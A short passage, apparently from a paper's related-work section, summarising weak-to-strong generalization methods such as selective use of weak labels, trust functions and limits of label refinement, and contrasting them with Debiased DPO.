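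Other methods assess each example separately. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a weak model's labels only for questions that the stronger model probably cannot answer itself. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates the probability that each weak label is correct, which can serve as an example weight. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, both training on weak labels and having the stronger model refine them give biased estimates. Debiased DPO avoids this bias because it measures the error on human labels instead of inferring it from the models.
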